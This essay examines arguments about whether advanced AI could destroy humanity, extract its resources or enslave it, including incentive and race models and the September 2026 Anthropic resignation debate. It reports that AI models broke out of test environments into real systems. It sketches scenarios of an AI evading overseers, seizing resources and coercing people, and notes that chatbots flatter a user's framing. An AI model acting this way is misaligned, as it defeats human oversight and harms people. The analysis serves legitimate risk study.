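# Destruction, resource extraction and enslavement by advanced AI: the arguments and their plausibility

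## The three feared outcomes and the terms of the dispute

Some researchers, executives and critics of the technology industry fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will destroy humanity, take the energy, land and materials people depend on, or enslave them. Others think these fears are overstated. Debate about what intelligent machines would do to society is as old as AI research, but for decades mostly specialists took part in it. In September 2026, the debate reached a mass audience.

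On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from its main rival, Anthropic. He wrote in a thread of posts that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to the blogger paddo in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said that he agreed with Coxon much more than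 he disagreed. Calls to slow development followed within days.

Neither Coxon nor Hubinger offered much evidence. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that Coxon produced no documents and no specific examples of recklessness. Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but feared that pressure to race would lead it to do so. GDN Online reported that Hubinger called the risk from existing models low and did not explain how later ones would kill everyone. The Next Web pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate, not a measurement or a company forecast. The computer scientist Wendy Hall suspected that some of this was marketing, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Her suspicion does not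 fit Coxon well, because he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. The September statements are good evidence that well-placed people sincerely hold these fears, but they provide little evidence about how any of the feared events would happen.

The statements also predict different events over different periods. Coxon's deadline is the end of the decade, while Hubinger's is 2036. Samuel Marks, another senior Anthropic researcher, wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment improves, after which "most people could die". The prediction that everyone will be dead by 2030 is separate from the prediction that most people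 will die at some point after a loss of control, and someone could have good grounds for only one of them.

### What AI is now, and what it might become

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human mental work at least as well as people do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Writers define both terms differently. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), uses "AGI" for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Its definition of superintelligence requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject the idea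 of AGI altogether, partly because they doubt that humans are general either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to such differences in definition.

Even a superintelligence would face physical limits. Genewein and colleagues point out that many experiments can't run faster than the physical processes they involve, and that building things takes time, energy and materials. These limits would slow some of the feared scenarios. The need for energy and materials is also part of the motive for resource extraction, since an AI with large plans would need a great deal of both.

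A misaligned AI is one whose effective goals differ from those its makers or users intended. It need not be hostile or conscious. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a place rather than to collect the coin. The two goals produced identical behaviour while the coin stayed in place, so the researchers could not have told them apart by watching the agent during training. Such misalignment is ordinary and mostly harmless. The dispute is about what happens when the misaligned system is also very capable.

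By December 2026 AI could do much of the work that had recently required experts. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof that the equations of fluid flow, under an outside force, can break down in finite time, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI generated in a single batch, many of them written in a language that lets a computer check each step. AI has also translated a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Much of this work comes from agents, which are programs that repeatedly query a model for the next step, carry it out, and feed back the result. In February Bengio and colleagues judged that agents lacked the capacity for sustained autonomous work that a loss of control would require. That judgement soon looked outdated,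 because over the summer models at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and got into real computer systems, as Huamani recounts in *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). An OpenAI researcher notes in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that models still need extraordinary amounts of data to become competent and learn only superficially once training ends, but no longer thinks these weaknesses limit the danger much.

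Even the most worried insiders are therefore talking mainly about successors to today's systems, though perhaps not distant ones. In an interview with Patel (2026), published as *Paul Christiano*, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down.

### Destruction, extraction and enslavement

Destruction is mass death, or the collapse of the systems that keep large populations fed, supplied and governed. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population and recovery remains possible. That threshold gives a useful sense of scale, but mass unemployment could meet it because it is based on the number of people affected. Destruction requires deaths or breakdown on that scale, so job losses alone do not qualify.

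Extraction means taking energy, land and matter at people's expense. A data centre that buys electricity without raising anyone else's bill or displacing anyone is using resources, as every industry does. If its demand pushes up the neighbours' bills, that is extraction on a small scale. In the extreme case, an AI-run economy would take so much land and energy that people could no longer live on what is left. Extraction is the easiest of the three fears to check because its milder forms can be measured today, but this also makes it the easiest to exaggerate. A claim about the extreme case needs more than evidence of rising power prices. It needs evidence of how far the growth would go and why nobody would stop it.

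Enslavement can mean coerced labour or lasting forced obedience, and the two need separate tests. Coerced labour is work extracted by force or threat, so anyone predicting it has to identify a party that wants human work and can compel it. Lasting forced obedience requires a ruler, human or machine, who can punish refusal and cannot be removed, but who need not want anyone's work. Grey and Segerie count a stable totalitarian regime of this kind among the worst possible outcomes of AI, alongside extinction. Unemployment and reliance on AI for most decisions are not enslavement in either sense.

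However, people in that last position may suffer disempowerment, the loss of real influence over the institutions that govern their lives, even if they survive in comfort and nobody threatens them.

### Why serious harm is not yet existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of either most of humanity's future prospects or its control over them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides it into three endpoints. Extinction means no living human remains. Irreversible collapse means people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means humanity has lost meaningful influence over its long-term course and every realistic way of regaining it. A disaster that kills billions reaches none of these endpoints if the survivors can rebuild and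 still govern themselves.

This means that anyone who argues from harm to extinction has a lot to prove. People live in widely scattered places, and some depend far less than others on power grids and global trade. An AI that wrecked the world's institutions would still need a way to reach everyone who was left. An argument for permanent collapse must likewise explain what would permanently prevent recovery, because a society that has not recovered after fifty years might still recover later.

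Sienicki and Sienicki set out the accounting as follows. Let *C* be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about, and let *Q* be the chance that humanity, once in such a catastrophe, avoids all three endpoints. Let *R* be the chance of reaching an endpoint without any such catastrophe. Then:

P(existential outcome) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + *R*

They supply no numbers, but invented ones show why the separation matters. Suppose two people both put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and both set *R* aside for the moment. If one thinks humanity would avoid the endpoints 95% of the time, the existential risk is 1%. If the other thinks humanity would avoid them half the time, the risk is 10%. Their estimates of permanent disaster differ tenfold even though they agree on the chance of catastrophe. News of another serious incident could raise both estimates without bringing them closer together,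 because only evidence about recovery would do that.

*R* is easy to overlook because it involves no dramatic event. Officials and firms might hand one decision after another to AI systems, each for a sensible reason, until people could no longer challenge the results or reverse the arrangement. Leaving *R* out of the sum means assuming that this cannot happen.

### Who or what would do the harm

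Press accounts usually give two routes to disaster. Axios's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), for example, names people who turn powerful AI into a weapon and people who lose control of it. Researchers commonly add systemic risks, which arise when many firms, states and AI systems interact and produce a result that none of them chose. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and Grey and Segerie use nearly the same division. Any of these routes could in principle lead to any of the feared outcomes, as the scenarios below illustrate.

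| | Destruction | Extraction | Enslavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **An AI acting on its own goals** | It evades its overseers and attacks infrastructure or releases a pathogen | It takes power, land and materials for a project of its own | It forces people to do physical work that it cannot yet do itself |
| **People using AI** | A group designs a biological weapon with AI's help | A firm or state seizes land and energy for data centres and factories | A ruler uses AI surveillance to find and punish all disobedience |
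| **Competition that nobody steers** | Rivals rush unreliable systems into power grids and armies, and failures spread | Each firm builds because the others do, until ordinary people cannot afford power or land | Institutions hand over decisions until people have no say; this is disempowerment, and becomes enslavement only if someone then uses force |

The rows call for different remedies. If researchers solved alignment in the narrow sense of getting an AI to do exactly what its user intends, most of the top row would disappear. The middle row could get worse, because a would-be tyrant or poisoner would have a perfectly reliable assistant, and the bottom row would hardly change. The rows also need different evidence. A model breaking out of a test environment is evidence about AI systems acting against instructions, but it is almost no evidence about whether a government would use an obedient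 one to suppress its population. Real cases will often mix the rows, as Grey and Segerie stress, but each part still needs support.

### The two central arguments and the reply

The lineage argument is that advanced AI will carry on the aims and habits of the firms, states and ideas that produced it, including the pursuit of profit, conquest and extraction. The incentive argument is that competition rewards developers for taking risks they consider too high.

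Coxon's thread relies almost entirely on incentives. He says Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but feel obliged to get there first because they believe no one else will act responsibly. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Marks gave a similar explanation, citing commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. The argument about incentives and the argument about developers' own appetites can fail separately, since a race could push well-meaning developers into recklessness, and a company with no rivals could still build its appetites into its machines.

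Others reply to both that the fears are overstated. The journalist Eoin Higgins, in *Hyster-AI* (2026), writes that fears of all-powerful models escaping human control "aren't based in actual reality". In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues in more detail that the alarm really concerns one narrow class of agents, those that developers equip with hacking tools, strip of most safety checks and leave running for days without supervision. Newport does not believe that such agents can become superintelligent on their own, and thinks that the companies could stop building them while losing almost no revenue. Yet he expects the agents to do serious damage if the companies carry on, and guesses that they do so because of a Silicon Valley ideology of salvation through technology. That explanation is close to the lineage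 argument, though Newport sides with the sceptics on extinction.

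## The argument that AI inherits the aims of its makers

Most people who make the lineage argument are novelists, reporters and humanities scholars, not AI researchers. They argue from the history of companies, empires and ideas instead of from how machines learn. Some expect AI to repeat the worst of that history. Others think the history explains why technologists believe in dangerous superintelligence, and take that as a reason to doubt the technologists.

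### Companies as slow AI

The science fiction writer Charles Stross (2018) claims in his published talk *Dude, you broke the future!* that companies are a form of AI, which people invented some time between 1553 and 1844. In law a company is an artificial person that can own property, sue and outlive everyone in it. It has goals, and it can replace any of its members, including the chief executive, much as a body replaces cells.

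Stross builds on a well-known thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns all the metal in the solar system into them. He thinks companies already behave somewhat like this. An electric car maker and a brewery make different products, but both need revenue, because a company without it goes bankrupt or a bigger one takes it over. He borrows the term instrumental convergence, which refers to the thesis that agents with very different final goals would want the same means. His main example is the car industry, together with the oil, road-building and insurance businesses around it. About one and a quarter million people die on the roads each year as a side effect of selling cars, though presumably nobody in those businesses intends the deaths.

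Stross acknowledges that the same example shows companies under some control. Cars in the 1950s did not come with seat belts as standard, and governments made manufacturers improve car safety. He worries that regulators act too late or end up serving the industry. The European Union's rule that websites must warn visitors about cookies appeared in 2011, about 15 years after it would have been useful, and the law would fall further behind software that changed faster.

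Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, made a similar comparison the same month in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. He discusses Elon Musk's scenario of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang argues that technology start-ups also chase growth single-mindedly, wipe out competitors and ignore the damage. In his view, the AI lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. Managers have this ability, but markets do not reward them for using it.

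Stross treats companies as a guide to how software will behave, while Chiang uses them to explain why rich technologists fear software. Chiang argues that billionaires assume a superintelligence would stop at nothing because that was their own attitude. He thinks their fears are probably sincere, but he doesn't think they reflect a real threat.

The comparison shows that an organisation can cause harm that hardly any of its members want. It is less convincing as evidence that profit is the cause. Soviet factories had no shareholders, yet they met their output targets with goods nobody could use. In both cases, organisations pursued a measurable target instead of what people actually wanted, and an AI built by a charity or a ministry could do the same as easily as one built by a start-up. Stross also notes that real companies have several goals at once, including the wishes of whoever is in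 charge. That makes them a poor match for a paperclip maximiser, and probably easier to restrain than one.

### Empire and the people who label the data

The journalist Karen Hao has contributed most to the colonial version of the argument. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022), her introduction to an MIT Technology Review series on the subject, takes up the view of a growing number of scholars that AI repeats the patterns of European colonialism, in which conquerors violently took land, resources and labour to enrich themselves. She developed the comparison in her book *Empire of AI* (2025), which draws on about 300 interviews, according to Hendrix's *Decolonizing the Future*.

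In *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, Hao lists parallels between AI companies and empires. The companies take the work of artists and writers and the posts of ordinary people. They claim land, energy and water for data centres, and hire cheap labour around the world to prepare their data. They call this progress and justify it by the need to beat rival empires. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, she added the fear of rogue AI to the list, because it lets companies claim that only they can keep the technology out of the wrong hands.

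Labour is the best documented of these parallels. People have to sort and annotate thousands of examples before an AI can learn to write, for instance, an autopsy report (Dawn, *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work*, 2025). A language model that learns from the internet also learns to reproduce its abuse, so OpenAI hired an outsourcing firm, Sama, to have people read and classify abusive text. Sama's workers in Kenya read descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture. TIME reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents and found that the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Daily Maverick (2025) describes the pay as barely above the minimum wage. "We were dealing with serious trauma," one of the workers, Richard Mathenge, told TIME. In 2023 he was among 150 African workers who voted to form a union of content moderators, and he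 and three former colleagues petitioned Kenya's parliament.

Later reporting suggests that conditions have not improved much. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, found that Kenyans were still underpaid for work on AI training, moderation and sex chatbots, and that some had organised as the Data Labelers Association. Le Monde diplomatique's *KI-proletarene i Kamerun* (2026) describes a student in Yaoundé who has spent his evenings for months in a cramped internet café, refining training data for very little money. Many others in the city do the same work, often with good degrees and without any employment rights.

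Hao wrote in MIT Technology Review that to say the AI industry is repeating the violence of slavery and conquest would diminish past traumas, though she later described some conditions in Colombia and Kenya as resembling indentured servitude. Most of this work is not coerced labour, because people took it out of poverty rather than being forced into it. That difference may matter little to someone with no other income, but it is important for forecasting, because a company that hires the cheapest willing workers would presumably drop them once software did the job for less.

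It is also debatable how much of the pattern is colonial. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes low wages, unpaid training time and a lack of mental health protection among data workers in the United States. The Data Workers' Inquiry, in which workers study their own workplaces, includes people in France and Germany as well as Venezuela, Syria and Kenya. This looks like ordinary cost-cutting, which affects people with little bargaining power wherever they live. Hao responds, in the interview with the AI Now Institute, that colonial rule dispossessed poorer countries, which is partly why they have little to offer except people, minerals and data. The pattern could reflect both cost-cutting and colonial history.

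A larger gap in the argument is that low pay for labelling is evidence about the companies, but almost none about what their AI will try to do. The Kenyan workers' labels helped ChatGPT avoid hateful and violent text, even though their working conditions were bad.

### Intelligence as a licence to rule

In a 2017 *Aeon* essay, the philosopher Stephen Cave described how Western thinkers have used intelligence to decide who should rule. Aristotle held that some people are slaves by nature because they lack the full power of reason. Colonisers later said much the same about the people they conquered, and in the twentieth century officials used intelligence tests to help choose whom to sterilise. Cave argued that people who have absorbed the idea that the clever may rule the less clever will naturally expect a cleverer machine to rule them.

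In a 2024 article in *First Monday*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that the effort to build AGI descends from eugenics. They trace this descent through transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings with technology. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word, was also a president of the British Eugenics Society. They then trace a set of overlapping movements from transhumanism to the people who fund and run AI companies. They want developers to build systems with a narrow, stated purpose, because engineers can test such systems properly, while nobody can say how to test a system meant to do everything.

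James O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025) traces the idea of superintelligence to the Cold War, when nuclear strategists at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, treated intelligence as pure calculation. The mathematicians John von Neumann and I. J. Good then imagined machines that improve their own design. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and an online community developed the idea into a theory, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made it respectable with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by calculation, supplied money and government contacts. O'Sullivan thinks executives adopted the idea because it was useful to them. A company can attract enormous investment by saying it is building humanity's last invention, and talk of the end of the world makes ordinary regulation seem petty.

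These accounts disagree about where the belief in a coming superintelligence came from. Chiang traces it to start-up culture, O'Sullivan to nuclear strategy, and Gebru and Torres to eugenics. Stross adds that it is a Christian heresy that reached Silicon Valley through Russian mystics. They may all be partly right, since an idea can have many sources. But with so many disreputable origins already proposed, finding another does little to show whether the belief is true. O'Sullivan's essay shows the practical weakness of arguing from origins. He warned against debating the alignment of "imaginary future minds", and by the following summer models at two companies had broken out of their test environments. The executives' motives for talking about dangerous AI had no bearing on whether that would happen.

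### How traits could pass from maker to machine

None of these writers sets out the argument from beginning to end, and several would reject its conclusion. A version that reaches the feared outcomes needs something like the following steps:

1. The companies and states that build advanced AI pursue profit, growth or power even where this seriously harms other people.
2. Their systems acquire those aims, or faithfully serve owners who have them.
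3. Greater capability lets the systems pursue the aims further, and removes limits that now hold companies and states back.
4. Law, public resistance and the builders' own second thoughts do not stop this.
5. Advanced AI will therefore probably take what people need to live, subjugate them or destroy them.

The first premise has good support, at least for harms well short of catastrophe. The second is harder to support, because there must be some way for a maker's traits to get into the machine or its use.

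Training is the most direct way for an AI to inherit its makers' aims. In his talk, Stross described a webcam that had trouble focusing on dark-skinned faces because its mostly pale-skinned designers had not tested it widely enough. He also described Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that internet trolls trained to produce racist and sexist abuse. Microsoft withdrew it within days. His example of a harmful objective is the social media feed, which the company tunes to hold attention. The feed shows people whatever alarms them, because alarm holds attention.

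These cases show that systems can pick up their designers' blind spots, the prejudices in their data and the commercial goals of the business, but a prejudice is very different from an ambition to conquer. The training text also contains opposing views, including the writings of both slave traders and abolitionists.

Failures in training also weaken the lineage argument. The coin-seeking agent that Bengio and colleagues describe had learned a goal that none of its makers held. If developers cannot reliably give an AI the aims they intend, they cannot reliably pass on their vices either. A defender could reply that revenue and viewing time are easier to pass on as aims than kindness, because they are numbers that a developer can train a system to raise. That is plausible, and it would mean that AI inherits its makers' cruder aims.

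An AI can also take on its owners' traits simply by obeying them, without having aims of its own. The best evidence that owners' aims would prevail comes from OpenAI, where in November 2023 a non-profit board with a duty to humanity dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to O'Sullivan, employees threatened to leave in large numbers, Microsoft, the main funder, offered to hire them and Altman, and then Altman returned and the board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that it was always about profit. The episode doesn't prove that, because the board's stated complaint was about Altman's candour and employees may have had several reasons to back him. But it does show that a board with a formal duty to humanity was defeated within days once the main funder and most of the staff opposed it.

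Ownership is the best supported of these routes because it requires no theory of how machines acquire goals. It leads mainly to resource extraction and domination by the people in charge, and much less easily to human extinction, since owners want to stay alive.

Finally, companies keep the systems that sell. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o, users who had grown attached to it protested until the company brought it back. Buyers' preferences can therefore shape which systems survive, whatever their designers intended. This should be mostly reassuring, because customers want software that works and does as they ask. But it offers no protection against harms that buyers do not notice or that fall on other people.

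### What a resemblance can prove

The best-known reply to Chiang is *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018). Alexander accepts much of the comparison between companies and superintelligent AI. In his view, both are non-human optimisers that could know what people value without caring about it. For example, the people at Facebook know that offline friendships matter, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

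Alexander rejects the inference that something is unreal because it resembles something else. Stars work by nuclear fusion, but that doesn't mean engineers can never build a fusion power plant. He also distrusts the claim that billionaires are projecting their own character onto machines, since a determined interpreter can find such a pattern anywhere. In his example, a patient says her husband hates their children. An amateur therapist decides that she is the one who hates them, but the husband turns out to be abusing them. Alexander adds that Chiang has the history wrong, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed the theory before the technology industry took an interest. O'Sullivan's account, though hostile to the theory, supports Alexander on this point.

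Several of Alexander's readers answered that Chiang was writing about capitalism and using AI only as a way into the subject. That fairly describes most of the essay, but Chiang also denies that the fears reflect a real threat, so it is reasonable to ask him for evidence about machines. He gives a little. He says superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could as easily imagine a kindly genie or a mathematician that proves theorems all day. But if a superintelligence might take almost any form, nobody can assume that most of the forms are safe, so this helps him less than he supposes. He also observed that robots were a long way from cooking scrambled eggs in a stranger's kitchen, which was true in 2017 but is little evidence of what AI can do without a body. His later case against runaway self-improvement, which Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra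 Klein Show* summarises, at least deals with the machines directly.

If a resemblance to capitalism cannot show that the danger from AI is unreal, as Alexander argues, it cannot show that the danger is real either, unless the two share a mechanism. People have drawn opposite conclusions from AI's origins. Hao calls AGI "largely rhetorical", an excuse for OpenAI to seek more wealth and power. Gebru and Torres regard the promises of utopia and the warnings of doom as products of the same ideology. Someone who cites these writers to support the claim that AI will enslave or destroy humanity has mostly misread them.

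One reader took a more defensible position in the comments on Alexander's post. The reader suggested that the most likely builders of a self-improving AI are companies that put money first, so the faults of capitalism are part of the danger from AI, perhaps the main part. On this view, the technical danger may be real, and the history is a reason to ask who will be handling it.

### Companies need people, and AI might not

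Another objection is that companies are made of people. Employees can refuse an order, leak a document or resign, and courts can send directors to prison. Chiang concedes that corporations do not operate autonomously. If AI systems would run without such people, the record of companies may be a poor guide to how those systems would behave.

The difference is real, but it does not make AI look safer, because the people inside a company are among the main things that restrain it. The OpenAI board lost in 2023 partly because the company could not function without its staff, and the Kenyan labellers could organise because somebody needed their work. Resignations and unions could not restrain a company whose staff were software. Stross anticipated this when he said that companies keep each person only while that person does the task more efficiently than a program. In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking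 — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl, who thinks that human groups have been superintelligent for thousands of years, gives a related warning that separating AI from people makes it dangerous.

An AI's independence from people would make enslavement less likely, but it would not rule out destruction. Employers exploit workers because they need them. An AI that needed nobody would have no use for forced labour, but it would also have one less reason to keep people alive and fed.

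The fourth premise, that nothing will intervene, faces the objection that AI's origins do not determine how it will turn out. Most of the lineage writers agree. Hao says that future AI is not predetermined, and in the interview with the AI Now Institute she gives the example of Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio broadcaster in New Zealand that wanted to transcribe its archive for people learning the language. It consulted its community throughout, built its own speech recognition tool and refused to give the recordings to large technology companies. A transcription tool is far smaller than a frontier model, so the example does not show that anyone could build the most powerful systems in the same way. It does illustrate Hao's claim that AI will carry on its makers' habits unless different people own and govern it. This conditional prediction is much easier to defend than the unconditional one.

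### What past conquests can show

People who expect the worst from superintelligence often cite the history of conquest. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each landed with a few hundred Spaniards and brought down an empire of millions. The East India Company began as a trading firm and came to govern and tax much of India, backed by its own army. Rome's Praetorian Guard existed to protect the emperors, but it murdered several of them and once auctioned the throne.

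Cases like these show that a small force can take over a large society, and that a hired protector can stop obeying. Cortés had the help of peoples who hated Aztec rule, and Pizarro arrived during a civil war, after disease had weakened the population. The divisions among the conquered mattered at least as much as the skill of the conquerors. An AI seeking power would probably look for human allies too, and would probably find some.

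A list of successful conquests cannot show how likely conquest is, because it leaves out the failures. The Norse gave up their settlement in North America, Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, and Napoleon's expedition to Haiti ended in the loss of the colony. Estimating the probability would require counting such failures and deciding which cases resemble the relation between people and an AI. The list also does not show that an AI would have a motive for conquest. The conquistadors wanted gold and land before they set sail, whereas the dispute about AI is over whether it would want anything similar. The conquistadors also needed people to work the mines and fields, which usually gave them a reason to keep some of the conquered alive.

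Some of the history counts against inheritance. Puritan colonists founded Harvard in 1636 to train ministers, and London merchants founded the East India Company to trade in spices. Both institutions drifted far from their founders' purposes, towards whatever kept them rich and influential. If AI systems drift in the same way, their makers' aims will be a poor guide to their behaviour, and the rewards and pressures around them will be a better one.

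## The argument that competition overrides caution

The incentive argument needs no view about anyone's character, only the premise that a developer who holds back loses to one who doesn't.

The bluntest version of this argument is an essay from early 2025, *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer with no academic background, later expanded it into a book, *Driven to Extinction* (funnyfranco, 2025). A. Nobody argues that safeguards cost money and make AI less useful, so the most reckless companies overtake the most responsible ones. The essay also claims that governments will not agree to stop, because each will suspect the others of carrying on in secret, and that the market would force chief executives to keep building AGI even if they all thought it was dangerous.

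The essay treats its conclusion as certain, but its reasons support only a claim that it is likely. A. Nobody calls a worldwide moratorium "highly unlikely" and a change of heart among a few powerful people "possible but unreliable", then concludes that the question "isn't if this happens, but when". A. Nobody makes the same jump when discussing how an AI might come to protect itself, writing that a careless command is "likely" to have this effect and, one sentence later, that it will. Even if each way of stopping the race is unlikely to work, the chance that at least one works can be considerably higher. If there were three independent ways, each with a 10% chance of working, that chance would be about 27%.

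A sounder way to get from likely to nearly certain is to show that the danger recurs. A 1% chance of catastrophe each year comes to 63% over a century. But the yearly risk would have to stay that high through a hundred years of reforms and safety research, and the essay gives little reason to expect this beyond the claim that competition never eases. A. Nobody also reports that ChatGPT found very few flaws in the logic, but as one commenter pointed out, chatbots often reinforce whatever framing they are given.

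Several researchers have worked out more carefully when competition defeats caution. Their models don't show that it always does.

### How rivals wear down each other's precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

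A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Suppose a team trims its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The price is an extra chance ε of disaster, but the team pays this only if it wins, which happens one time in *n*. Setting the gain equal to the price gives:

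*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), or complete safety if this comes to more than 1

With more rivals, each team is less likely to be the one whose carelessness counts, so carelessness costs it less.

Information turns out to be dangerous too. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader takes precautions only in proportion to its lead, and a close second place pushes it to take almost none. For teams with the greatest enmity (*e* = 1) and μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

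| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Both results have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams gamble. When capability also matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams makes the race safer because a weak team becomes less likely to win. When enmity and μ are both low, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own.

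The zero in the table counts against the view that caution must lose. Each of those two teams considers the other's success as bad as a disaster, yet both take every precaution because cutting corners gains them too little. Teams also stay cautious if they don't much mind losing to each other. But the finding about information is a problem for arms control, which normally relies on each side knowing what the other is doing. Armstrong and colleagues recognise that secrecy might make a race safer but would also make agreements harder to reach.

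### Why a worse disaster might not deter anyone

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the threat of a disaster, however large, would not frighten competitors into stopping if the disaster would hit everyone alike.

Let *V* be the value of a working AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it works safely, and *D* the loss that each side suffers if it doesn't. If the loser of the race gets no share of the prize, the two sides can expect:

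Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

Each side would rather lead than follow whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π. The disaster doesn't affect this preference because the follower suffers it too. But it does count in deciding whether deployment is worth doing at all, which requires *V* to exceed (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the gap between these two thresholds the suicide region. Inside it, each side deploys first even though it expects to lose by doing so.

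Invented numbers can illustrate how wide the gap can be. Suppose AGI has a 90% chance of working and costs 9 to deploy, and each side would lose 900 if it failed. Each side would rush to deploy once the prize reached 10, but deployment would not be worthwhile for the leader until the prize reached 110, or for the two sides together until it reached 210. If the disaster were ten times worse, the leader's break-even point would rise to 1,010, but both sides would still rush at 10.

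Tan adds that good intentions can make this worse. A developer who thinks its methods are safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, and that reason gets stronger as the potential disaster gets larger. In the same example, a developer that puts its chance of success at 90% and its rival's at 80% would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing, because it expects to prevent 90 of harm and lose 9. Coxon described a similar motive among Anthropic's staff. Two rivals can easily each think they are the safer one, though at least one of them must be wrong.

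The cancellation depends on a strong assumption, however, which is that waiting changes who runs the risk without reducing it. Tan does let safety improve with research time, but the comparison gives the leader and the follower the same chance of a safe result, as if the rival would deploy immediately. If waiting gave both sides another year of safety research, the disaster would no longer cancel out. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race has already started and a rival's acceleration is the default. That could well be true in the last weeks of a close race, but it is much harder to accept for the years before.

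### How much risk each extra racer adds

A small game shows what depends on this assumption. Two developers seek a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be careful or to rush. At equal speed they have even odds, while a lone rusher wins 90% of the time. If either rushes, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that destroys the prize and costs each of them *L*. If both are careful there is no disaster. One developer's expected payoffs are:

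| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Be careful** | 50 | 9 − 0.1*L* |
| **Rush** | 81 − 0.1*L* | 45 − 0.1*L* |

If the rival rushes, rushing is better by 36 however large *L* is, because the disaster appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, as in Tan's argument. Being careful is better only if the rival is also careful and *L* exceeds 310.

Below 310, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual care. Above 310, it becomes a stag hunt. Mutual care and mutual rushing are both stable, and each side wants to be careful only if it trusts the other to be. The larger the disaster, the less trust this requires. At *L* = 400, a developer should be careful only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will be. At *L* = 1,000, it needs to be only about 34% sure. A worse disaster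 therefore does deter rushing, unless each side is certain that the other will rush.

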